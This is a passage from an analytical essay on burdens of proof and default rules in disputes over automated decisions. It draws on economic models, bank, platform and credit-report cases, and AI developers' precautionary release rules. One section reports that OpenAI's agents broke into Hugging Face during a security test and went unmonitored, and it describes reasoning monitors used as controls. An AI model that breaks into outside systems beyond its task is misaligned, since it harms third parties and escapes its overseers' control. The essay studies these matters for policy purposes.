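Rules that make each side disclose its records could even out these costs. But Hay noted that a party may be able to bury the important document among many others and leave its opponent to pay for the search.

### What silence proves

In these examples, the operator always has the file, but often neither side has proof, and the adjudicator has to decide what to infer from the missing evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two interested parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works better even if the investigator is on average as well informed as they are. Shin attributes the whole advantage to the arbitrator's power to allocate the burden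 of proof.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the operator is right in half of all disputes. It can prove its case 80% of the time when it is right, while the affected person can prove hers only 30% of the time when she is right. Nobody can forge proof. An investigator as well informed as the average of the two finds the proof 55% of the time, whoever is right, and otherwise tosses a coin.

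| How the adjudicator decides | Cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| Investigates alone, and tosses a coin if there is no proof | 22.5% |
| Hears both sides, and tosses a coin if neither has proof | 22.5% |
| Hears both sides, and finds against the person if neither has proof | 35% |
| Hears both sides, and finds against the operator if neither has proof | 10% |

Hearing both sides helps only if the adjudicator holds silence against the operator, which would usually have had proof if it were right. When neither side has proof, the odds are 70 to 20 that the person is right. The burden should therefore fall on the better-informed side, and placing it on the other side is worse than tossing a coin. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) similarly derives a rule for the arbitrator that changes with the parties' information.

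In this example, giving the person better records would not reduce errors. If she could prove her case 50% of the time instead of 30%, the error rate under the best rule would stay at 10%, because she already wins when nobody has proof. Raising the operator's chance of proving its case from 80% to 90% would halve the error rate. In an earlier draft with the same title (1996), Shin traced the advantage to this kind of increasing return on a party's information.

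Whether a party with proof produces it depends on what it expects the adjudicator to do. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, describe a patient who can get only limited evidence that a doctor was careless. If courts hold a doctor's silence against him, careful doctors produce their notes, so silence suggests carelessness. Otherwise, even careful doctors don't bother, so silence suggests nothing and the courts are right to ignore it. Either pattern can last because doctors and courts are each responding sensibly to the other. Assigning the burden of proof to doctors moves everyone to the first pattern, in which careful doctors produce their notes.

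They also found that a more active judge could do without such a rule by announcing during the case how she will decide if she hears nothing more. A benefits reviewer could do the same by telling the agency in writing that she will cancel the debt in 30 days unless it sends the payslips.

### When evidence is cheaper for one side

An operator with its own lawyers and engineers can keep producing evidence long after an affected person has run out of money. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this in a 2006 draft of *The War of Information*. In their model, two advocates take turns paying for information. Whoever is behind must pay for more or give up, and the judge makes a ruling once one of them gives up.

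Suppose that both sides are equally likely to be right. The operator keeps paying to continue the hearing until the judge is 90% sure the operator is wrong, but the person can afford to continue only until the judge is 60% sure the person is wrong. Under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard, the operator wins 80% of these cases, and the judge is right only 66% of the time. If each side could hold out until the judge was 75% sure against it, the judge would be right 75% of the time. The judge weighs the information correctly in both cases, but she is right less often in the first because the hearing ends too early.

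The best burden of proof in this model favours the side whose evidence costs more. If the operator wins only when the judge is more than 60% sure it is right, the operator starts out behind and has to pay for information to catch up. Gul and Pesendorfer found that the best threshold more than makes up for the difference in costs, so the side with higher costs wins more than half of the cases even though it is right in only half. This result comes from an early draft, and the abstract of the published version (2012) does not mention it. It would also be hard to apply, because a tribunal would need to know both sides' costs.

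### If the adjudicator cannot read the evidence

None of these models describes a reviewer who cannot follow a technical file. Hay's court, like the one in his work with Spier, always reads the evidence correctly. Shin's arbitrator can verify the submissions he receives. The court in Demougin and Fluet's model may see only part of the evidence, but none of what it sees is forged, and it understands why each side might withhold some. Gul and Pesendorfer's judge weighs every piece of information correctly, but if the information is very imprecise, both advocates stop paying for it and the judge does no better than a coin toss.

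Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, come closer to the reviewer's position. Both sides have all the evidence, and each offers its own interpretation, as in their example of a merger case where rival economists present models that the tribunal could not have built. A court that can always tell which interpretation is more likely gets the best one from both sides, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more honest rival. If the court makes mistakes, both sides exaggerate, and its decisions lean towards the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation.

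In the model, λ (lambda) represents the court's skill. If one interpretation is L times as likely as the other to have produced the evidence, it wins with probability L^λ / (L^λ + 1). With L = 9, the better interpretation wins 90% of the time when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 0.5 and 55% when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0, it wins half the time, however good the evidence. A reviewer who knew that her λ was close to zero would do better to ignore both experts and keep her initial estimate.

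A default can still affect the evidence such a reviewer receives. Suppose $100 is at stake and the operator is right. Its raw logs cost $10 to produce and would persuade her 5% of the time. A plain explanation with the payslips attached costs $40 and would persuade her 60% of the time. If the operator has only a burden of production, it sends the logs, because any relevant file is enough and the logs cost less. If it has the burden of persuasion, the logs have an expected return of $5 and the explanation $60, so it pays for the explanation. A burden of persuasion can therefore bring out evidence in a form the adjudicator can use, whereas a burden of production does not.

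The threat works only if a usable explanation costs the operator less than it is worth. If the explanation cost $70, the operator in the example would send nothing and lose despite being right. The reviewer must also be harder to persuade when the operator is wrong. If an AI advocate could write an equally convincing explanation for a false debt, the reviewer would receive more readable files but make no better decisions.

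### Disputed cash withdrawals in the United States and Britain

American and British banks used similar cash machines under opposite rules on the burden of proof, which allows a comparison outside the models. In 1980 Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer in New York, sued over $800 in withdrawals she denied making. She had evidence that she was at work at the time, and the bank had computer records. The judge believed her. He refused to hold that a credible witness faces a burden of proof she can never meet when computer records conflict with her testimony. By then Congress had shifted the burden of proof in such disputes to the bank through the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

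Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, described the contrast with Britain in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). British banks told customers that their systems could not be at fault, so the customer must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have used the card. The customer in effect had the burden of proof, because the bank held the records and had already taken the money from her account, and she had to persuade somebody to make it repay her.

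According to Anderson, dishonest claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, and the reversed burden encouraged banks there to adopt cameras and better cryptography. A camera above a cash machine records who was standing there, so the burden may have led banks to create evidence they would not otherwise have had. Hay's model leaves this out because its file exists from the start. Anderson's later paper *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) argues that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands became careless because customers could almost never prove them wrong. It adds that American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

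A bank that assumes every complaining customer is lying has little reason to look for its own careless mistakes. Two men convicted in Britain in 1992 exploited one such mistake. They stood in queues at cash machines in Winchester, watched customers type their PINs and picked up discarded receipts. The receipts carried the full account number, which the men copied onto blank cards.

The threat of losing does not always bring out the evidence either. John Munden, a police constable in Cambridgeshire, complained to the Halifax building society in 1992 about six withdrawals, worth £460, that he said he had not made. The Halifax insisted its system was secure, and in 1994 magistrates convicted him of attempted fraud. On appeal, his lawyers asked for their own expert to examine the system. The Halifax refused, the judge rejected its computer evidence, and Munden won in 1996. In Hay's terms, the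 Halifax apparently stood to lose more by opening its system to an outsider than by losing the case. An operator whose records could help thousands of other claimants, as Fujitsu's did in the Horizon cases, has an even stronger reason to accept losing one case.

British law has since moved closer to the American rule. The Payment Services Regulations 2009, which implemented an EU directive, require a bank to prove that a disputed payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical breakdown. The bank's record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The regulations that replaced them in 2017 keep these rules and also require a bank alleging fraud or gross negligence to supply supporting evidence.

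Much still depends on how a judge reads the bank's records. In 2009, shortly before the first regulations took effect, Alain Job sued the Halifax at Nottingham County Court over about £2,100 in disputed withdrawals. Relying mainly on the bank's computer log, the judge accepted that somebody had used Job's own card and PIN. The card no longer existed. A judge who cannot test what a log means may find it just as convincing even after the burden of proof changes.

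### What the bank comparison can show about cause

The contrast between the United States and Britain fits the idea that banks take more care over security and evidence when they bear the burden of proof, and Anderson describes a plausible way for this to happen. But the two countries also differed in many other ways. The United States had thousands of banks, most of them small, while Britain had a few large ones, and American customers may have been readier to sue. Anderson advised lawyers acting for British customers, which gave him unusual access to the details but also put him on one side of the dispute.

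The rules also affect the statistics. A bank is likely to record a loss when it refunds a disputed withdrawal, but may record nothing when it rejects the complaint. British figures from the early 1990s would therefore understate false debits by an unknown amount.

British banks had largely replaced magnetic stripes with chips and PINs by 2006. Most American banks waited until about 2015, although they had carried the burden of proof since the late 1970s. Their delay makes sense if refunds were cheaper than new cards and machines. A burden of proof gives an operator a reason to spend money on evidence only while doing so costs less than losing disputes.

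### Platforms that send nothing

A large recent set of default decisions comes from social media. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes over a platform's decisions to certified bodies outside the courts. Most of these bodies charge users nothing. Their decisions do not bind the platforms, though the platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, asks the platform for the disputed post, or for the last post that led the platform to suspend an account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It began issuing default decisions during its first reporting period (*Transparency Report*, 2025). In the year to March 2026, it made more than 10,200 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were defaults (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

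| What the user disputed | Decided by default | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, has had a similar experience. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that the body made 66% of its decisions on restricted content without the information it needed, in cases where it had expected the platform to supply the content. It decided nearly all of these cases in the user's favour.

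The threat of default has clearly not been enough to make platforms send evidence. Appeals Centre Europe says that the share of cases in which it receives content has stopped rising. Hay's rule offers an explanation, because the platform may have almost nothing at stake. A platform that loses by default can leave the account suspended, and it pays for the procedure either way. Eder and colleagues report that content was ultimately handled as User Rights had recommended in about 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

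A user who wins by default may therefore gain very little. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from frustrated users who feel that the process has fallen short. Their favourable decisions don't include a finding on whether they broke the rules, so the platform has nothing to correct and the users have no reasoning to present to a court.

### Does a silent platform know that it is wrong?

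In Hay's first example, a silent operator is always wrong. Platforms give other reasons for not sending evidence. Some have told Appeals Centre Europe that they cannot find the content. Others have sent only the text of the user's profile. YouTube sent nothing in the centre's first reporting period, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, and later sent its first pieces of content. An Austrian body blamed a complicated process for connecting with platforms in about 44% of its admissible cases, according to Eder and colleagues.

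If the defaulted cases had gone like the reviewed cases of the same type, users would have won about 1,750 of the suspensions, 620 of the removals and 690 of the disputes over content left up. That is about 3,060 of 7,300, or 42%, so by this rough estimate more than half of the default wins went to users who would have lost on review. The overall 59% user win rate in reviewed cases overstates how often users would have won the defaulted cases, because few of the reviewed cases were suspensions.

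The estimate is fragile because platforms chose which suspensions to send. If they sent the ones they expected to win, users would have won more than 35% of the others. But if they sent whatever they could find, 35% may be about right. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed around 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested through the platforms' own appeals. This is a rough baseline at best, because the platforms were reviewing themselves and the appeals covered every kind of dispute.

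Some platforms respond to a dispute by reversing their decision instead of sending evidence. User Rights first passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before anyone rules on the case. Eder and colleagues found that 35.8% of completed cases ended in such a reversal. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. A platform that concedes when it sees that it was wrong is doing what Hay's defendant does. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether the risk of default prompted these reversals or a second look would have been enough.

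The centre could often review content that a platform had left up by following the user's link, and only about a third of those disputes ended in default. About 97% of suspension disputes did, because the user could not supply the evidence herself. This suggests that giving the adjudicator direct access may work better than threatening the operator with default, although the two types of dispute differ in other ways. The centre also reviewed 56 suspensions each from Facebook and TikTok, even though it had three times as many eligible disputes of all kinds about Facebook. TikTok, which usually follows User Rights' decisions, may therefore supply evidence more often, but the report does not say how many suspension disputes each platform had.

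These figures are a poor guide to defaults that cost the operator money. A manufacturer that ignores a disclosure order under the EU's new product liability rules risks paying damages, whereas a platform risks only a decision it can ignore. The evidence in the platforms' cases is also missing rather than too hard to follow, since the centre's reviewers can judge a post once they see it.

The dispute body could test this directly if platforms agreed to carry out default decisions in a randomly chosen half of suspension disputes. It could then compare how often platforms sent the content in each half. After ruling on the defaults, it could also ask for the content in a random sample of them, with a guarantee that the result would not change, to estimate how many of the users who won by default had been right.

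## Do defaults that favour affected people slow or stop decisions?

A default that favours affected people may bring out better evidence and still be a bad rule if it stops decisions from being made. Opponents of reversed burdens often raise this objection, which can refer to several problems. A company may drop a useful system because it expects to lose disputes about it. An official or developer may have to delay a decision until somebody proves that it is safe or correct. Disputes may also arrive faster than reviewers can hear them. The evidence on dropped systems consists mostly of forecasts, but there are records of delayed decisions and overloaded reviewers.

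### Useful systems that never launch

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow judges a rule by what people do once they know about it. He assumes that people go ahead with an activity if its benefit to them exceeds the expected sanction, which is the chance that a court will make them pay multiplied by the amount. Making claims easier to prove raises the expected sanction for harmful activities, deterring some of them. Because courts make mistakes, it also raises the expected sanction for harmless activities, and some people give those up too, which Kaplow calls chilling. One of his examples is a doctor who avoids high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit.

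Suppose 100 operators are each considering launching an automated system. Their expected profits are spread evenly between €0 and €100,000 a year, and an operator drops its system if its expected liability is higher than its expected profit. All the figures here are invented.

| | 80 sound systems | 20 faulty systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability if claimants have the burden | €5,000 | €30,000 |
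| Expected liability if operators have the burden | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Systems dropped if claimants have the burden | 4 | 6 |
| Systems dropped if operators have the burden | 16 | 12 |

Reversing the burden stops six more faulty systems and 12 more sound ones. The sound systems would have earned €12,500 each on average and the faulty ones €45,000 each, so the total loss is €420,000. The reversal is worthwhile if each faulty system would have done more than €70,000 of harm a year. If customers would also have gained €50,000 from each sound system, the break-even figure rises to €170,000.

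Reversing the burden of proof changes the plans only of operators whose profit is close to their expected liability. Under either rule, an operator would launch a system that earns €90,000. A reversed burden mostly discourages systems that barely make a profit, which can include some that matter a great deal to a few users, such as a diagnostic tool for a rare disease.

Kaplow concludes that courts should demand very strong evidence where liability could discourage, or "chill", a lot of harmless activity and the harmful kind does little damage and is hard to deter, but accept weak evidence where little harmless activity is at risk and the harm is extreme but easy to deter. Under the ordinary civil standard, courts decide only whether this defendant is probably liable, which in his view has almost nothing to do with the best threshold. The formal model in Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence,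 and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011) supports this, and he attributes the difference from earlier work to chilling, which simpler models left out.

Stricter proof can increase the number of innocent defendants who lose, because the lower risk of losing encourages more operators to launch. If 50 harmless systems are running and each has a 10% chance of wrongly losing a case, five lose on average. If stricter proof cuts that chance to 6% and the number of harmless systems rises to 90, an average of 5.4 lose.

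Kaplow sets aside the question of who should win an exact tie. But a default for disputes that adjudicators cannot follow would decide many cases, so operators would respond to it much as they would to a lower threshold of proof. His argument is hard to apply because, as he accepts, the relevant quantities are many and difficult to measure. It also fits companies better than public bodies, because an agency does not weigh profit against damages, and a legislature can order it to keep running a system that loses most of its disputes. In some cases, such as Robodebt, discouraging use of the system would have been a benefit.

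### What each side predicted for the EU presumptions

The European Commission predicted that the AI Liability Directive would increase the use of AI. According to the text on EU Monitor, people who answered the public consultation worried that each country would adapt its own liability rules, raising costs for companies, especially small ones, and holding back the uptake of AI. According to the impact assessment estimates summarised in the proposal, common rules would raise the production value of the affected cross-border trade by 5% to 7% and add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market.

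These are forecasts that nobody can check, because the directive was withdrawn. The Commission's internal reviewers rated a draft of the assessment "positive with reservations" (European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022)). The estimated gain also comes from replacing 27 sets of rules with one, and a uniform rule that favoured operators could have produced much of it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether easing the claimant's burden would deter operators.

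Industry groups and their lawyers forecast the opposite. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, warned in *Key messages on European Commission's proposal on the AI Liability Directive* that the test for ordering disclosure was too vague. It expected more litigation, less innovation, higher premiums and some insurers refusing to provide cover. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, predicted that the changes to product liability law would increase legal uncertainty for technology companies, and said that the Commission's assessment did not sufficiently account for this. Both sides based their arguments on legal certainty but disagreed about whether the new rules would provide it.

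Freshfields, writing for manufacturers, predicts that the presumptions in the new Product Liability Directive may reverse the burden of proof in practice. It also expects some defendants to disclose more than they have to, because the directive leaves unclear what counts as a failure to disclose. This second prediction is plausible, since a company that risks a presumption of defect has good reason to send too much. Judges who already struggle with technical files would then have more to read.

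None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how many products companies would withhold. The American vaccine industry is a rare case where liability drove useful products off the market. As the US Supreme Court described it in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), people filed nine product liability suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

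Those claimants had the ordinary burden of proof. In 1986 Congress responded with a compensation scheme that presumes a vaccine caused a child's injury if the injury is on a list and appears within a set time after vaccination, unless the government shows another cause. A small tax on each dose pays for the awards, and the law caps some of them. In exchange, the manufacturers got a predictable cost. This is one industry with an unusual product, but it suggests that companies may fear large, unpredictable bills more than the burden of proof.

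### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Kaplow treats decisions about whether to permit future conduct separately because they resemble a doctor's choice of treatment. A regulator may sensibly approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if it helps those patients greatly and its side effects are mild. AI companies face a similar decision when their tests do not settle whether a new model has a dangerous ability. Some have adopted a default of applying stricter safeguards until the doubt is resolved.

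The AI developer Anthropic applied such a rule to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required a higher level of protection for any model that had reached a set threshold of ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but for Opus 4 it "could not rule out the need" for the higher level. So it released the model with extra security and with classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content. It said it might remove these measures if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

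The default outcome here was extra protection, so the doubt did not prevent the release. Anthropic had started preparing the measures before it needed them. It reported a moderate increase in computing costs and accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

The written rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter at its highest level, "Critical". A model reaches this level for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on the safeguards before it has made a formal finding.

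OpenAI had to apply this in August 2026 to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company had reason to slow down, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
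| 18 August | OpenAI reports a pause of about two weeks in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra has reached the Critical level and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities |
| 5 November | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to a small group of vetted customers |

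OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the first controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and could interrupt risky actions. OpenAI continued the parts of its work on Astra that met the new rules.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the release came 27 days after the company announced its doubt. It is unclear how much of that time was delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, but the company had not published a release date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says only that it delayed parts of development and release over "several weeks".

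The break-in also makes it hard to tell how much delay the default caused. "Path to Astra" ties the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, whereas OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the doubt about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The large run was on hold until 28 August, three weeks after the announcement, but OpenAI does not say when the hold began. The "cannot rule out" rule seems to have contributed to a delay of a few weeks at most. That is much less than opponents of precautionary defaults tend to fear, though the developer was well funded and wanted to release the model.

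The delay was short partly because OpenAI could end it by putting in place safeguards that it considered sufficient. It did not have to prove that Astra was harmless, and by the time of the release it had concluded that Astra did have the dangerous ability. If the rule had banned release until somebody disproved the danger, Astra would still be unreleased.

The same idea could apply to a disputed debt. An agency that must obtain the payslips before collecting can meet that requirement, but if it must wait until nobody doubts the software, it may never collect anything.

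*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power and had covered all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. OpenAI warns users that the checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. Restricting access to a tool can also reduce safety, because defenders who wait for it leave flaws open for longer. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to build working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

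The rule's main weakness is that the operator is also the adjudicator. OpenAI's advisory group advises on whether a threshold has been crossed, and its leadership decides. A default for cases of doubt has no effect when the company has no doubt, as had just happened. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

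Competition also gives developers a reason to weaken the rule. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that the company withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

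These defaults may cause longer delays in future. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that its stricter requirements slow the pace of releases. It gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Bulk disputes about credit reports

Even if each decision is quick, a protective default can fail because too many people use it. American credit bureaus have had this problem for decades. They must delete any entry they cannot verify in time, and this rule attracts credit-repair firms, which charge customers for improving their records. Some of these firms dispute every unfavourable entry, true or false, and then dispute it again, hoping that a lender will miss a deadline.

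The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, found that in 2011 consumers contacted the three largest credit bureaus about 8 million times to dispute between 32 and 38 million entries. Credit-repair firms can have millions of customers. In 2023, the companies behind two leading brands, Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, accepted a $2.7 billion judgment for charging illegal advance fees, not for filing false disputes, and the regulator later sent refunds to about 4.3 million people.

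Many disputes are nevertheless well founded. For a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports. Of these, 262 disputed a possible error that mattered, and 206 of them, about four in five, got at least one change. Since careful disputes lead to changes this often, bureaus cannot dismiss disputes as a nuisance.

The three credit bureaus' response to bulk filing hurt careful consumers. When people complained to the regulator about their credit reports, the bureaus often closed the complaint if they suspected a credit-repair firm had written it. An honest person who had copied a template from a website could be mistaken for a customer of such a firm. The share of complaints in which the bureaus reported giving relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021. The regulator criticised the bureaus for speculating about who had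 sent complaints.

If disputes arrive faster than an agency can review them, a deadline lets some people win automatically. Suppose that reviewers in the overpayment example can settle 1,000 disputes a month, but 1,300 now arrive. After ten months, 3,000 people are waiting, which is three months' work. If the agency must cancel any debt it has not reviewed within 90 days, from then on it cancels about 300 a month without review, or 23% of all disputes. People who hear about this have a reason to file, which raises the share further. Without a deadline, the agency loses no debts this way, but the queue keeps growing and people who owe nothing wait longer and longer for an answer.

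### Are AI tools adding to the queue?

A chatbot can write a fluent complaint letter in a minute, so the number of complaints is likely to rise. Evidence for this is limited because offices rarely record how people write their letters.

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to about 3.2 million in 2024, and most concerned credit reports. Complaints had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before AI chatbots were in wide use, so credit-repair firms and online templates, rather than AI, may explain much of the later growth too.

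Software security offers a clearer example that is also closer to the technical disputes at issue here. Daniel Stenberg leads the team that maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project paid people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each false report still took several volunteers' time, because a plausible account of a flaw looks the same as a true one until an expert checks it. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

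Yet AI tools also helped curl. In September 2025 a researcher used several of them to list suspected faults, which led the team to fix dozens of real bugs. The list was useful because he knew enough to check the results first.

In some systems too few people complain, so more filing would be an improvement. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Several services now use AI to draft such appeals. If new appeals succeeded only half as often as existing ones, more than a fifth would succeed, and each success would get someone money they were owed and had previously gone without.

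Court records show that litigants are using AI, but not whether it makes them sue more often. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred decisions in which a court dealt with invented citations or other AI-generated errors. Many of these errors came from people without a lawyer, who might have gone to court anyway.

### What filters cost honest challengers

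One way to keep a protective default workable is to require the challenger to make an initial showing before the operator has to answer. The EU's disclosure rule requires a plausible claim, but Freshfields points out that the directive leaves open whether logical coherence is enough. If it is, the requirement will stop almost nobody, because an AI model can write a coherent claim for anyone. A better test would ask for a fact that takes some knowledge of the case, such as the employer and the fortnight in which the agency got the figure wrong.

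Suppose that 2,000 people now dispute overpayments each month, 500 of them rightly, and reviewers can still hear 1,000 cases. Without a filter, half the cases run out of time and 750 people escape debts they owe. Now suppose that people must answer the agency's questions to get a hearing, and that 450 of those who are right and 550 of the others can do so. Reviewers can hear all of these cases, but 50 people who owe nothing lose without a hearing. If the reviewers decide every case correctly, the filter is the better rule unless wrongly charging someone is more than 15 times as bad as wrongly excusing someone. But if AI tools raise the number of others who can answer convincingly from 550 to 1,200, then 650 cases a month still run out of time, and the same 50 people still lose without a hearing.

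Requiring an initial showing shuts out the people with the worst records. Robodebt recipients, for example, could not find payslips from years before. The agency should therefore ask only for what an ordinary person would remember, and accept a statement when the documents are gone.

Time limits on filing mainly catch people who have moved house, fallen ill or been too frightened to open the letter, although the limits look fairer because they apply to everyone. They do little against bulk filers, whose software tracks the deadlines. A limit of 30 days may suit a bank customer whose app alerts her to every payment, but someone who has lost her home may need several months. A right to file late with a good reason would exclude fewer of these people, though somebody must then judge the reasons.

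Filing fees address the problem that filing has become almost free. If a challenger pays $30 to dispute a $200 debt and gets the fee back if she wins, disputing is worthwhile when her chance of winning is above about 13%. In theory, a refundable fee therefore stops only cases with little chance of winning. In practice, it can also stop people with strong cases who don't have $30 when they need to file.

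From July 2013, a worker who claimed unfair dismissal in a UK employment tribunal had to pay £1,200 to reach a full hearing. Poorer workers could apply for a reduction. The tribunal could order the employer to reimburse a worker who won, but many employers did not pay what tribunals ordered. The number of claims fell by about two thirds and stayed down. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, though it should have risen if the fees had screened out bad claims. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court struck the fees down because they prevented access to justice.

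Those fees were high, and lower ones might have done less damage. Another option is to charge only those who file in bulk. Since April 2025, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, has charged claims-management companies and other professional representatives £250 a case after their first ten each year. It refunds £175 if the customer wins. Consumers who complain for themselves still pay nothing.

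This protects people who can write their own complaint, which AI tools make easier, but it disadvantages those who need a representative for a small claim. Suppose a company representing a customer keeps 30% of a £500 payout, or £150. After the reduced fee, it makes £75 if the customer wins, and it loses £250 otherwise. It needs a 77% chance of winning to break even, so it will turn away a customer whose chance is 60%.

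Agencies can also shorten the queue without turning anyone away by deciding a common question once. If 1,000 people dispute debts that rest on the same way of matching income records, a tribunal can examine the method in a few test cases and apply the answer to everyone. Honest challengers must wait for the test cases, and a weak test case could lose the point for all of them. In Robodebt, by contrast, Carney's rulings against income averaging did not bind the department, and each remaining recipient still had to bring the same dispute alone.

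## Do judges, juries and AI judges apply the default they are given?

A default changes outcomes only if the adjudicator notices that she cannot tell who is right and then follows the rule. She may instead settle on whichever side seems slightly better and record that as a finding, so the default is never applied. Researchers have looked for the effect of burdens of proof in real hearings and in experiments with mock jurors. Experiments on debate between AI systems also give some evidence, although they were designed to measure something else.

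### One judge, one file, two burdens

In the United States, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act entitles disabled children to a suitable education at public expense. Parents who think a school district's plan for their child is inadequate can challenge it at a hearing. The Act does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted the school district to pay for a private school. The administrative law judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district should have carried the burden and sent the case back. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The case resembles an experiment on burdens of proof, in that moving the burden reversed the result.

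The U.S. Supreme Court restored the original allocation in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), holding that the burden of persuasion falls on the party seeking relief. Education Week (2005) reported that Justice O'Connor acknowledged this is usually the parents in practice. The parents' best argument was that a litigant should not have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The majority answered that the Act already gives parents access to school records and the right to an independent evaluation. It also expected the rule to rarely matter, because "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise".

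### Special-education hearings after the ruling

Skidmore and Zirkel (2015), in *Has the Supreme Court's Schaffer Decision Placed a Burden*, tested that expectation on 257 published hearing officer decisions, 192 from before the Schaffer ruling and 65 from after it.

| | Before *Schaffer* | After *Schaffer* |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that named or applied a burden of proof | 31% | 77% |
| Of those, decisions that put it on whoever requested the hearing | 30% | 88% |
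| Decisions that the parents won | 46% | 38% |
| Decisions in which the officer wrote that the burden settled a close case | 0 | 0 |

Hearing officers learned the rule, since they cited it far more often. But none wrote that it had decided a case, and the fall in parents' success rate was small enough to be due to chance.

The study's evidence that burdens do not matter is weaker than it first appears. With only 65 later decisions, the figures are consistent with anything from a 21-point fall in the parents' success rate to a rise of about six points. The ruling also changed less than its fame suggests, because parents already carried the burden in 57% of the decisions that put it on one side before 2005, against 73% afterwards. A burden can also change who files, as in Hay's model. If parents with borderline cases stopped filing or settled, the success rate could stay level even though the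 rule had seriously harmed some families.

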